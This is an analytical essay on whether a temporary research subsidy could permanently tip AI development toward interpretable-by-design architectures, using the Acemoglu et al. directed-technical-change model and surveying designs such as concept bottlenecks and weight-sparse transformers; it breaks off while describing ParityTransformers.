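# Subsidy size and tipping thresholds for steering AI toward interpretable architectures

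## Interpretable AI and the case for a temporary subsidy

Interpretability is the study of what AI models compute internally and why they produce the outputs they do. Most AI systems in wide use are large neural networks, programs governed by billions of numerical weights, and even their engineers cannot explain in much detail how those weights lead to a given answer. Some researchers build networks that people can read more directly, but these usually cost more for the same performance, and companies seem to invest little in them. This raises the question of whether a government or a philanthropist could fund research on readable systems for a limited time and make them good enough that companies keep developing them on their own.

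The idea of a temporary subsidy comes from environmental economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with clean and dirty technologies and shows that, under certain conditions, a temporary tax or subsidy is enough to shift research permanently from dirty to clean. Applying this result to AI requires five premises, any of which could be false.

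### Opaque and interpretable models

Programmers decide what each line of ordinary software does, whereas the developers of a neural network choose its architecture, training data and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that making a model is more like growing something than designing it.

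Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for organizing its concepts tidily. One result is *superposition*, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons. With just two neurons, a network could store "dog" as activity in the first, "tax" as activity in the second, and "violin" as activity in both. This works as long as dogs and taxes rarely come up together, but someone who looks only at the first neuron can't tell a dog from a violin. Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer and keep the patterns nearly independent, so the network rarely mixes them up, though a person inspecting one neuron at a time still does.

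An *opaque model* is one trained only for performance, so anyone who wants to understand its inner workings has to reverse-engineer them. *Post-hoc interpretability* methods try to explain such a model after training. A model is *interpretable by design* if its developers built or trained it so that people can read part of its computation directly. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for telling these apart. In a model that is interpretable by design, the readable part must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing it changes the output.

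In a concept bottleneck, a network's output depends only on a layer of units trained to match concepts that people already use. For example, a network that examines chest X-rays and recommends whether to call the patient back could have a layer of 20 units, each trained to match a sign that radiologists use, such as fluid in the lung or an enlarged heart. One part of the network, $g$, maps the image $x$ to the concepts, $c = g(x)$, and another part, $f$, maps the concepts to the recommendation, $y = f(c)$. If the "fluid" unit is high but a doctor can see that the lung is clear, she can set the unit to zero and get the recommendation the network would have made if it had detected no fluid.

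To study a finished opaque network that does the same job, a researcher can record its internal activity on a few thousand X-rays, label the X-rays that show fluid, and fit a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activity. If the probe is accurate, information about fluid is present somewhere in the network, but the network doesn't necessarily use it to make its recommendation. Other post-hoc methods intervene on the internals and so identify causes, but Gao and colleagues point out that these methods' findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model.

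The line between the two kinds of model isn't perfectly sharp. A strict concept bottleneck discards anything the 20 signs don't cover, so some designs add a side channel that lets extra, unlabelled information reach the output. This recovers performance but makes the model less readable. There is also no agreed measure of how readable a model is, and most interpretable designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale, so their cost at the frontier is uncertain.

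### Why firms may underinvest

A company that makes its models interpretable pays the whole cost, but much of the safety benefit goes to others, whom it can't charge. If the company catches a dangerous flaw before release, it also protects bystanders who never bought anything and rivals who would have shared in the backlash.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a milder version of this problem. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers, and they bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice. The firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend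 too little, because it recovers only part of the value its spending creates for everyone else through the fee.

That matters for interpretability because the provider chooses the architecture. A travel agency can fine-tune somebody else's AI model, but it can't easily rebuild it around a concept bottleneck. The model of safety spending covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and it treats that spending as extra training data that never makes the product less useful. Providers should be more reluctant to adopt an interpretable architecture that reduces performance. Competition to be first probably makes them more reluctant still. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, and cites earlier work in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful.

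AI companies already invest in interpretability, but almost all of this work seems to be post-hoc. According to Axios, every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Some of the motives are commercial, since a company that understands its models can improve them more easily and may cope better with rules that require explanations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorises 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, made up 24% of them, with a dozen papers from Anthropic alone. "Safety by design" made up 3% (two papers). That category includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, so it isn't the same as interpretable by design, and the count misses unpublished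 work and anything since mid-2024. Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design to progress slowly without money from outside the companies.

Even the post-hoc work may be motivated in large part by conviction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's early investment in looking inside models had essentially no commercial value. The better post-hoc methods work, the more attractive they make opaque models, which doesn't help a rival architecture whose main selling point is that people can read it.

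The other reason for underinvestment is that researchers go where the profits and tools already are, which would happen even if nobody cared about safety. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which an architecture that trains efficiently on today's chips attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment until its dominance looks inevitable.

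Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar case from the incumbent's side. Companies have committed enormous sums to hardware for the current approach, and universities have trained a workforce for it. Research on an alternative is riskier, takes longer to pay off and could make those investments less useful. The paper also concedes that cheaper alternatives become harder to ignore as training gets more expensive. But its examples of alternatives, systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains, are very different from current AI. An interpretable neural network is much closer to the incumbent. It can often run on the same chips, and the same engineers can build it. Some designs lose this advantage. For example, networks in which most weights are zero are easier to interpret but run inefficiently on current hardware.

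### Direction, tipping and lock-in

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) states that "technological change has a direction as well as a rate". The *direction of research* is which technology researchers choose to improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can steer it. A subsidy is one way to do so. A *temporary subsidy* raises the reward for work on a lagging technology for a limited period. *Tipping* happens when that technology becomes good enough for researchers to keep choosing it after the payments end. *Lock-in* happens when the leading technology attracts the research that keeps it in the lead, so that small policies have no lasting effect.

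*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses the example of cars. Both electric and petrol cars were on the road at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. More petrol cars meant more filling stations and mechanics, and a bigger market for anyone who could improve the engine. A small grant for battery research in 1950 would probably have produced some better batteries, but most car engineers would then have carried on with petrol. A large enough subsidy, kept up for long enough, could have produced an electric car that manufacturers wanted to improve for their own profit.

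Acemoglu and colleagues derive this behaviour from two forces. Improvements to a widely used technology sell more copies, which favours the leader, while improvements to a scarce one sell at a higher price, which favours the laggard. When buyers switch easily between the two technologies, the effect of market size is stronger than that of price. Researchers also build on earlier work in the same technology, so the leader's advantage compounds. A subsidy can be temporary because this compounding starts to work for the former laggard once its technology is advanced enough.

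### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Research can remove most of the gap in performance per dollar between interpretable and opaque models.
2. Buyers would treat the two kinds of AI as substitutes, so that a better interpretable model takes customers from opaque ones.
3. Research on interpretable models builds on itself, with each advance making the next more rewarding.
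4. That research draws less on progress in opaque AI than on its own past progress, so there is a threshold to cross.
5. A subsidy that somebody could actually fund can make interpretable models improve faster than the opaque frontier until they cross the threshold.

If all five hold, a temporary subsidy could permanently change the kind of AI that researchers work on. If one fails, the outcome depends on which one.

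Part of the performance gap may be permanent. A concept bottleneck model loses any information its concepts leave out, and adding more concepts reduces this loss but may not eliminate it. A temporary subsidy can still work if the permanent gap is small, because interpretable models could make up for it by getting further ahead elsewhere, but the tipping threshold will be harder to reach. If the gap is large, buyers will return to opaque models when the subsidy ends, and the funder will have to either subsidize interpretable models permanently or ask for a law.

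Whether buyers would substitute one kind of AI for the other matters just as much. In the climate model, if clean and dirty energy are only weak substitutes, policy has to be permanent, because a richer economy goes on using more of both. Similarly, AI research might tip towards interpretable models while opaque ones kept spreading. The two kinds of AI could even be complements. A hospital might use an opaque model to make diagnoses and an interpretable one to check them, in which case progress in either raises demand for the other. A subsidy would then increase the use of interpretable AI without displacing the opaque kind.

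Suppose instead that interpretability research doesn't build on itself, perhaps because researchers have to work out a readable version of each new architecture from scratch. A subsidy would then produce results while it lasts but few afterwards. However, in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, a study of clean energy, Donald (2025) points out that lock-in weakens if ideas get harder to find as a technology advances, because this slows the leading technology more than the lagging one. Diminishing returns for both interpretable AI and its competitors would therefore make a temporary subsidy less effective, but would also remove some of the reason for wanting one.

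The policy changes most if the fourth premise fails. If interpretable models can borrow freely from progress in opaque AI, they advance along with it, and there is no lock-in to break. Donald argues that this is the case in clean energy. Tesla's first prototype, for example, was a petrol car whose engine the engineers had replaced with batteries. When his model of US transport leaves out such borrowing, the best subsidy for clean innovation starts at 347.5% of the general gap between the private and social returns to innovation, then declines over a century. With borrowing included, and carbon priced at its full social cost, the best subsidy is smaller but lasting, averaging 38.4% of that gap over the same century.

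The transition is slow, though. In Donald's model, after a reform combining a $51 carbon price with a subsidy equivalent to a 30% tax credit, clean transport technology takes 83 years to get halfway to its new long-run position. AI research moves much faster than car design, so that figure doesn't apply to AI, but AI may face the same trade-off, in which the borrowing that removes lock-in also makes it harder to push out the rival technology.

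Finally, the subsidy may be too small because the leading models keep improving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year over the 14 years to 2024, and that better algorithms doubled its effective value every eight months. If a programme only slows the growth of the gap between interpretable models and the leading ones, interpretable models will still be behind when it ends, and researchers will go back to the leading architecture. Waiting makes this worse because the gap widens in the meantime and takes a longer intervention to close, as Acemoglu and colleagues argue about clean energy.

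A separate objection is that tipping, though possible, is unwise. Gans finds that when regulators are unsure which of two technologies is harmful, it can be better to invest further in the leading one, so that it becomes good enough to be worth using despite the harm. For AI, this would mean spending the money on opaque models and on making them safer. I think the objection has force for ordinary harms.

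It has less for catastrophic ones, because his main case assumes that two steps of progress always outweigh the damage, and people who worry about catastrophic AI risk deny this.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a calibrated model of tipping for interpretable AI. The closest work is about a different question. For example, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies to competing developers who trade safety against performance, and finds that subsidizing the more productive developer can widen its lead and push the other to neglect safety. It doesn't model rival architectures or a tipping threshold between them. Any figure for the size or length of a tipping subsidy in AI, including those below, therefore illustrates what the mechanism implies under stated assumptions and is not an estimate.

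## The tipping threshold in the economic model

Acemoglu and colleagues derive tipping in a model with two technologies, clean and dirty, and a fixed number of researchers who choose between them. In the application to AI, clean stands for interpretable and dirty for opaque. A few steps of algebra give two short formulas, one for the size of the subsidy and one for its duration.

### Two technologies and one pool of researchers

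Firms in the model make a final good from a clean input and a dirty input, such as wind power and coal power. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily they switch between the two. When the clean input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty input that firms buy rises by about ε%.

Workers make each input with machines that suit only that input. A fraction α of the revenue from each input pays for machines, and the rest pays wages. Machines vary in quality, and "productivity" here means their average quality, $A_c$ for clean machines and $A_d$ for dirty ones. The productivity gap is $G = A_d/A_c$.

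At the start of each period, every researcher picks one technology. She is then randomly assigned a machine of that type and improves it with probability η. A success multiplies the machine's quality by 1 + γ and gives her a patent for one period, during which only she can sell it. Later researchers start from the improved machine. Acemoglu and colleagues set η to 2% a year and γ to 1, so a technology improves by 2% a year if all the researchers work on it and not at all if none do.

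A success favours the leading technology because it multiplies existing quality. Doubling a machine of quality 10 adds 10 units, whereas doubling one of quality 5 adds only 5.

### What a researcher can expect to earn

Researchers go wherever the expected profit, Π, is higher. The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

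where $p$ is the price of an input and $L$ is the number of workers who make it. The first fraction compares the chances of success, which are equal in the examples below unless stated otherwise. Next comes the *price effect*. An improvement is worth more if the input sells for more, and the exponent is there because a higher price also leads producers to buy more machines. The *market-size effect*, $L_c/L_d$, reflects the fact that more workers need more machines. The last term is the *direct productivity effect*, the advantage of starting from better machines.

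Suppose that dirty machines are twice as productive as clean ones, that α is 1/3 and that ε is 3. The direct productivity effect is then 1/2 and the price effect is 2, so they cancel. Workers can move between the two inputs, so wages must be equal in producing both. The wage is proportional to $p^{1/(1-\alpha)}A$, so if $A$ is half as large in clean production, $p^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, whose ratio between the two inputs is the price effect, must be twice as large. The clean input therefore costs $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.6, times as much as the dirty one.

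The other two effects cancel, so relative profits depend on market size. When the clean input is 1.6 times as expensive and ε is 3, firms spend about 40 cents on it for every dollar they spend on the dirty input. Wages are the same fraction of revenue in both sectors, so clean production employs 0.4 workers for every worker in dirty production. Multiplying the three effects gives 2 × 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4, so clean research pays 40% of what dirty research pays, and nobody does it without a subsidy.

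The same steps work for any gap and any elasticity:

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}\approx G^{-(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, point out that profits in the model are proportional to revenue, so researchers target the technology with the larger sales. A funder who knows neither G nor ε can therefore estimate the relative reward for research from relative sales, provided the market is in the equilibrium the model describes.

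The approximation leaves out one detail of timing. Researchers start from last period's machines, but prices and employment also reflect the improvements they make this period. Let $s_c$ and $s_d$ be the shares of researchers in clean and dirty work. The exact expression, which is equation 18 in Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\left(\frac{1+\gamma\eta_c s_c}{1+\gamma\eta_d s_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)-1}\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

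with $A_c$ and $A_d$ now taken from the previous period. The middle term is close to 1 when a period is short or ε is modest. It matters more when ε is large, because each researcher's best choice then depends on what the others do.

### The size of the subsidy

A subsidy multiplies the profit from clean research by S. Researchers switch once S is large enough to offset the disadvantage in the formula above:

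$$S > G^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

With a gap of 2 and α = 1/3, the exponent is 4/3 at ε = 3 and 6 at ε = 10, so the subsidy has to multiply the reward for clean research by about 2.5 and 64, respectively. The exact condition, which Acemoglu and colleagues give in a footnote, adds a factor for the improvements that researchers make within one period. With their five-year periods, this factor raises the required multiple to 2.6 at ε = 3 and about 103 at ε = 10. With one-year periods, the multiple at ε = 10 would be about 71.

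A funder with a fixed budget needs the formula the other way round. The largest gap that a given subsidy can overcome is

$$G_{\max}=S^{\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}}$$

Doubling the reward for clean research is enough to make researchers switch to it if the gap is below about 1.7 at ε = 3, or below about 1.1 at ε = 10. A tenfold reward raises these limits to 5.6 and 1.5. If the gap is above the limit, no researcher switches, because they all still earn more from dirty machines. Donald calls this the binary view of policy in this literature, in which an intervention either causes a complete switch or does almost nothing.

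The formula for the required subsidy depends on whether the gap is measured in machine quality or in price. Twice the machine quality lowers the dirty input's price by a factor of only about 1.6, because quality enters prices with the exponent 1 − α. For a gap measured as a price ratio P, the condition becomes $S > P^{\varepsilon-1}$. A twofold difference in price then requires a subsidy multiple of 4 at ε = 3 and 512 at ε = 10. Comparisons of AI architectures usually report performance or computing cost, and the two formulas give very different subsidy multiples for the same number.

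The machine share matters too, though less than ε. Acemoglu and colleagues chose 1/3 because it is roughly capital's share of national income. At a machine share of 1/2, the same gap of 2 would require a subsidy multiple of 2 at ε = 3 and about 23 at ε = 10. A larger machine share narrows the price difference produced by a given quality gap, so the leader's market is less dominant.

### How long the subsidy has to last

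While the subsidy holds all researchers in clean work, clean machines improve and dirty ones stand still. The subsidy can end when clean research pays better without it. If both kinds of research succeed equally often, this happens close to parity, so the duration is approximately

$$D\approx\frac{\ln G}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth rate of the subsidised technology. A gap of 2 takes about 35 years to close at 2% a year. The exact condition requires clean machines to be slightly ahead, by about 2% at ε = 3 and 8% at ε = 10 in the five-year version of the model. This adds roughly one year in the first case and four in the second.

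The size of the subsidy doesn't appear in this formula. Once S is high enough to move all the researchers, a larger payment can't speed up their work, because there are no others to hire in the model. The funder also doesn't have to keep paying the initial rate. As the gap closes, sales of the clean input grow and its researchers earn more from the market, so they need a smaller subsidy.

| Years since the start | Gap, G | S needed at ε = 3 | S needed at ε = 10 |
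|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The required multiple falls much more steeply at ε = 10. Most of the decline happens in the first decade, while the gap is still large. But in either case, a subsidy that stops in year 20, with two-thirds of the gap closed, has no lasting effect. Dirty research is still more profitable at that point, so all the researchers return to it and the gap widens again.

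These durations assume that clean research is as productive as dirty research. If it succeeds half as often, the initial subsidy has to be twice as large, about 5 rather than 2.5 at ε = 3, and clean machines improve by only 1% a year. They also have to reach about 1.7 times the quality of dirty machines before their larger market makes up for the lower chance of success, so the subsidy would have to last about 122 years. For interpretable AI, then, how productive the research is matters at least as much as the present gap in performance.

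### Why easy substitution cuts both ways

A high elasticity of substitution allows a temporary subsidy to work, but it also makes the required subsidy very large. When buyers switch readily, a technology with a modest lead in quality wins nearly the whole market, and research then concentrates on that technology. This keeps the dirty technology ahead until the subsidy moves the market past the tipping point. The same effect then keeps the clean technology ahead, so the subsidy can end.

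Donald finds that *learning by doing*, in which a technology improves because people produce more of it, has the same effect as a higher elasticity. It helps whichever technology already sells more, so it can't free a lagging technology from lock-in, although people often credit it with the success of solar power. It enlarges the clean technology's lead only after the switch.

The high-elasticity case is more expensive, but by much less than the multiples suggest. A funder has to raise the income of clean researchers to what dirty research would pay them. At S = 2.5, clean researchers already earn 40% of that amount from the market, and the subsidy covers the other 60%. At S = 64, they earn under 2% from the market, and the subsidy covers the rest. The initial subsidy per researcher is therefore only about 1.6 times as large in the high-elasticity case, even though S is more than 25 times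 as large.

The comparison also changes if we hold relative sales fixed instead of the quality gap. Easier substitution then shortens the time the subsidy is needed but doesn't increase its size. Suppose the dirty input earns ten times the revenue of the clean one. The required subsidy multiple is about 10 at any elasticity, because relative research profits match relative revenue. But the quality gap implied by those sales is 5.6 at ε = 3, which takes 87 years to close at 2% a year, and under 1.5 at ε = 10, which takes 19 years.

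Acemoglu and colleagues run simulations that are closer to this second comparison. They choose the starting qualities to match world production of fossil and non-fossil energy from 2002 to 2006. The subsidy in their optimal policy is smaller and shorter at ε = 10 than at ε = 3, which they attribute to the smaller initial gap. The policy also includes a carbon tax, which is more powerful when substitution is easier. A 10% tax on the dirty input raises the relative profit of clean research by about a third at ε = 3, but multiplies it by 2.6 at ε = 10. Even so, a tax alone is an expensive way to redirect research. In one of their scenarios with ε = 10, the initial carbon tax has to be 40 times higher without a research subsidy.

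Because ε is in the exponent, even small disagreements about its value can lead to different policy conclusions. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report estimates between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy, and above 3 for electricity production. In a comment on the original paper, Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2012) call its choice of elasticity unrealistic and find that other values, together with different assumptions about how nature absorbs carbon, lead to very different results. Nobody has comparable estimates for two kinds of AI model, so we use ε = 3 and ε = 10 only to show how sensitive the result is to ε.

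### Redirecting research and ending the use of the old technology

A subsidy can tip research without driving the dirty technology out of use. Once all researchers have moved to the clean technology, dirty machines no longer improve, but people may still buy more of the dirty input as the economy grows. Whether they do depends on whether the elasticity exceeds a second threshold, $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.5 when α = 1/3.

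Above this threshold, the two inputs are *strong substitutes*. Clean production draws workers away from dirty production fast enough that use of the dirty input eventually declines. If clean machines improve by 2% a year, use of the dirty input falls in the long run by about 2% a year at ε = 3 and 11% at ε = 10. But the decline starts slowly. In Acemoglu and colleagues' simulations, the clean input takes 30 years to reach 90% of production at ε = 10 and over 100 years at ε = 3, even when all research switches to clean technology immediately.

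If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are *weak substitutes*. Research still tips toward the clean input and stays there, but production of the dirty input keeps growing, at about 0.3% a year if ε is 1.25. One reason is that clean innovation makes the final good cheaper, and the machines for dirty production are made from that good. A temporary subsidy might then be enough to make good interpretable models available, but not to get opaque models out of dangerous uses.

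When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements and the exponent in the profit formula changes sign. Researchers then earn more by improving the lagging technology, because buyers need both inputs and the worse one limits production. Clean technology catches up without a subsidy, after which researchers divide between the two technologies and both improve at the same rate. A temporary subsidy can speed this up, but there is no threshold beyond which clean research crowds out dirty research.

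Energy-saving technology is an example of this. Firms can't easily replace energy with labour or capital, so when oil became expensive in the 1970s, research shifted towards saving energy. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite work on the US economy in which this response keeps energy's share of spending fairly stable in the long run, although demand hardly reacts to prices in the short run. Research didn't need to be tipped towards saving energy, because higher oil prices had already made that research more profitable.

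Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss a variant in which research makes existing dirty machines less polluting instead of replacing them. A subsidy for this research has to be permanent, because better dirty machines and cleaner dirty machines complement each other. Post-hoc interpretability likewise leaves opaque models in place, so funding it wouldn't start the process the tipping formula describes.

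### How far the result depends on its assumptions

In the basic model, all the researchers move in a single period. This creates a coordination problem if the elasticity ε is above $(2-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2.5 when α = 1/3. Clean research then becomes more profitable as more researchers join it, because their improvements enlarge the clean market within the same period. With a gap of 2, ε = 10 and five-year periods, a researcher needs a subsidy multiple of about 103 to leave dirty machines if she expects everyone else to stay, but only about 40 if she expects everyone else to switch. Both outcomes are stable for any subsidy between these values. At ε = 3, the range is only from 2.4 to 2.6.

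Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, shows that the original paper doesn't settle which outcome applies and uses different ones in different simulations. He treats the lower figure as a minimum and rejects the higher one as more than a government would need. For an upper bound, he proposes a third method, in which researchers compare what they would earn if they all did clean work with what they would earn if they all did dirty work. In the original calibration with ε = 10 and a high discount rate, the initial subsidy is about 25% larger under his upper bound than under the minimum. At ε = 3 the difference is negligible. The large range at high elasticities suggests that a funder could save money by getting laboratories to commit jointly, since each would then expect the others to switch.

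The assumption that dirty technology stands still shortens the estimated length of the subsidy by more. It follows from the fixed pool of researchers, in which every person who joins clean research leaves dirty research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous call this "not an innocuous assumption". If only three-quarters of the researchers moved, clean machines would improve by 1.5% a year and dirty ones by 0.5%, and closing a twofold gap would take 70 years instead of 35. If half moved, the gap would never close. If the subsidy instead attracts newcomers from other fields while the existing researchers stay where they are, dirty technology keeps improving at its old pace, and clean technology has to improve faster than that to catch up.

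Greaker and Heggedal (2012), in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change*, object to a different assumption, that patents last only one period. Researchers in the original model therefore ignore later sales, even if the clean market will be large in twenty years. Greaker and Heggedal let an inventor keep her profits until somebody makes a better version of the machine. With ε = 10 and a carbon tax that rises over time, researchers then switch to clean technology immediately, making the research subsidy unnecessary. A temporary subsidy is still needed with ε = 3, where clean technology starts further behind.

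Longer patents alone cannot replace a subsidy. Greaker and Heggedal find, as the original paper did, that without any regulation all research stays dirty. Researchers switch because they expect a rising tax, and longer patents make that expectation matter to them. The equivalent for AI would be a credible promise of future rules that favour interpretable models. A company that expected such rules might start work on interpretable models with a smaller subsidy, or with none if the gap were small enough.

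Even perpetual patents leave some reason to subsidize. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that an inventor improves today's machine and every later machine that builds on it, but can't charge for all of those improvements. In *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change* (2018), Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl combine forward-looking researchers with decreasing returns, so that each additional researcher in a technology achieves less. They still conclude that governments should give priority to clean research. Once most researchers work on clean technology, each clean invention helps more later inventions and is more likely to be replaced by one of them, which widens the gap between its value to society and its private value.

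Patent length also affects how the subsidy should change over time. *Linking Environmental and Innovation Policy*, which models research on reducing pollution, finds that the subsidy should start high and fall steadily if patents are finite, but stay constant if they last forever. In *Directed Technical Change With Capital-Embodied Technologies*, Lennox and Witajewski (2014) assume that each technology is built into capital that wears out slowly. The best policy then has higher and longer-lasting subsidies for clean research, because firms are slow to abandon what they have bought.

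### When researchers are costly to move

*Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) adds to the 2012 model the difficulty of switching research fields, such as from combustion engines to batteries. Researchers who switch to clean research are less likely to succeed in their first period, and this penalty grows with the square of the share of all researchers who switch at the same time. If the penalty is 5% when everyone switches at once, it is 1.25% when half of them do. The formula doesn't specify the cause, which could be retraining or the difficulty new firms have in raising money.

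She first asks what happens if a government ignores this cost and pays the subsidy that the original model recommends. With a penalty of just 5%, the policy fails completely. The original subsidy is barely large enough to make clean research worthwhile, so a small extra cost leaves dirty research more profitable, and nobody switches to clean research in the first period. Dirty technology then improves, which makes the same subsidy even less adequate in the next period, and the economy never leaves the dirty path.

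The failure is total, but a slightly larger subsidy avoids it. In the formula above, a 5% loss of research success requires a subsidy multiple about 5% larger, or roughly 2.65 instead of 2.5 for a gap of 2 at ε = 3. Nowzohour likewise finds that the optimal policy with this small loss is very close to the original one. Paying exactly the minimum is risky because underpaying loses the whole effect, while overpaying wastes some money. The result gives no reason to think that moving researchers is impossible.

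Larger penalties for switching also make the best transition slower. She tries 25%, 50% and more for a complete switch in one period. Spreading the move out reduces the penalty: if a third of the researchers move in each of three periods, a 25% penalty shrinks to under 3% in each. The best transition takes between 10 and 30 years, compared with 5 in the original model. Even with this slower transition, the subsidy has to be larger in the first few periods, because the new entrants need compensation for their lower chance of success while dirty technology continues to improve. The subsidy ends after 50 to 60 years, and the size of the penalty has little effect on this duration.

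Switching from opaque to interpretable models is probably easier than switching from engines to batteries, since the same engineers can often build both kinds of model. But the first researchers to switch would give up familiar tools and their track record in their old specialty. A subsidy that only matches what they could earn on opaque models would not compensate them for that loss.

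## The productivity gap of interpretable architectures

The argument's first premise is that research can close most of the gap in performance per dollar between interpretable and opaque models. The examples above used a twofold gap to keep the arithmetic simple. The overhead reported for real designs ranges from a slowdown of perhaps 15% to a 1,000-fold increase in computation, and much of that range reflects how much of the model people can read. The premise looks plausible for designs that expose part of the computation, but doubtful for the one design that lets a person follow a computation from start to finish.

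All of these designs are variants of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* copies information from one token's list to another's, and then a small network called an MLP processes each list separately. An output layer turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. The designs differ in which parts of this process they make readable.

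### Weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can have thousands of connections, so it is hard to tell what any one connection does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept across many neurons.

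The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. Each task has two possible answers, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the *circuit*, the smallest set of neurons and connections that can still do the task when everything else is frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers froze the circuit instead and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the model needed the circuit to do the task.

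The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and a person can check every step. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

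A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. I find this successful prediction from reading the circuit more persuasive than the circuits' small size.

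The achievement is still narrow. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through each by hand in about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary transformer of the same ability. Research could reduce this gap. For example, many neurons in the current sparse models end up permanently inactive, and the training software doesn't yet take full advantage of the zero weights.

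But they doubt that weight-sparse models can ever match ordinary ones, because of how chips work. Graphics chips are fast when they fetch and multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any place, which would leave less room for arithmetic.

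They therefore think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. One of their proposals is to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them to learn what to look for inside opaque ones. Weight-sparse research would then be more useful as an aid to post-hoc interpretability than as an alternative to opaque models.

### ParityTransformers

A less expensive approach restricts the activity passing through the network rather than the weights. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, the ParityTransformer. Before each MLP, it rewrites the token's list of numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only those features. The dictionary can have far more entries than the list has numbers, which reduces the need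 for concepts to overlap as they do in superposition.

Earlier designs of this kind stored the dictionary in memory and loaded it at every layer, which was slow. A ParityTransformer computes each entry only when needed. The chip derives each feature's pattern of plus and minus signs from the binary digits of the feature's index number. Each sign depends on whether a particular subset of those digits contains an even or odd number of ones, which is where "parity" comes from. The resulting patterns are nearly independent. The dictionary is also hierarchical, so the network can search the most promising branches instead of scoring every feature.

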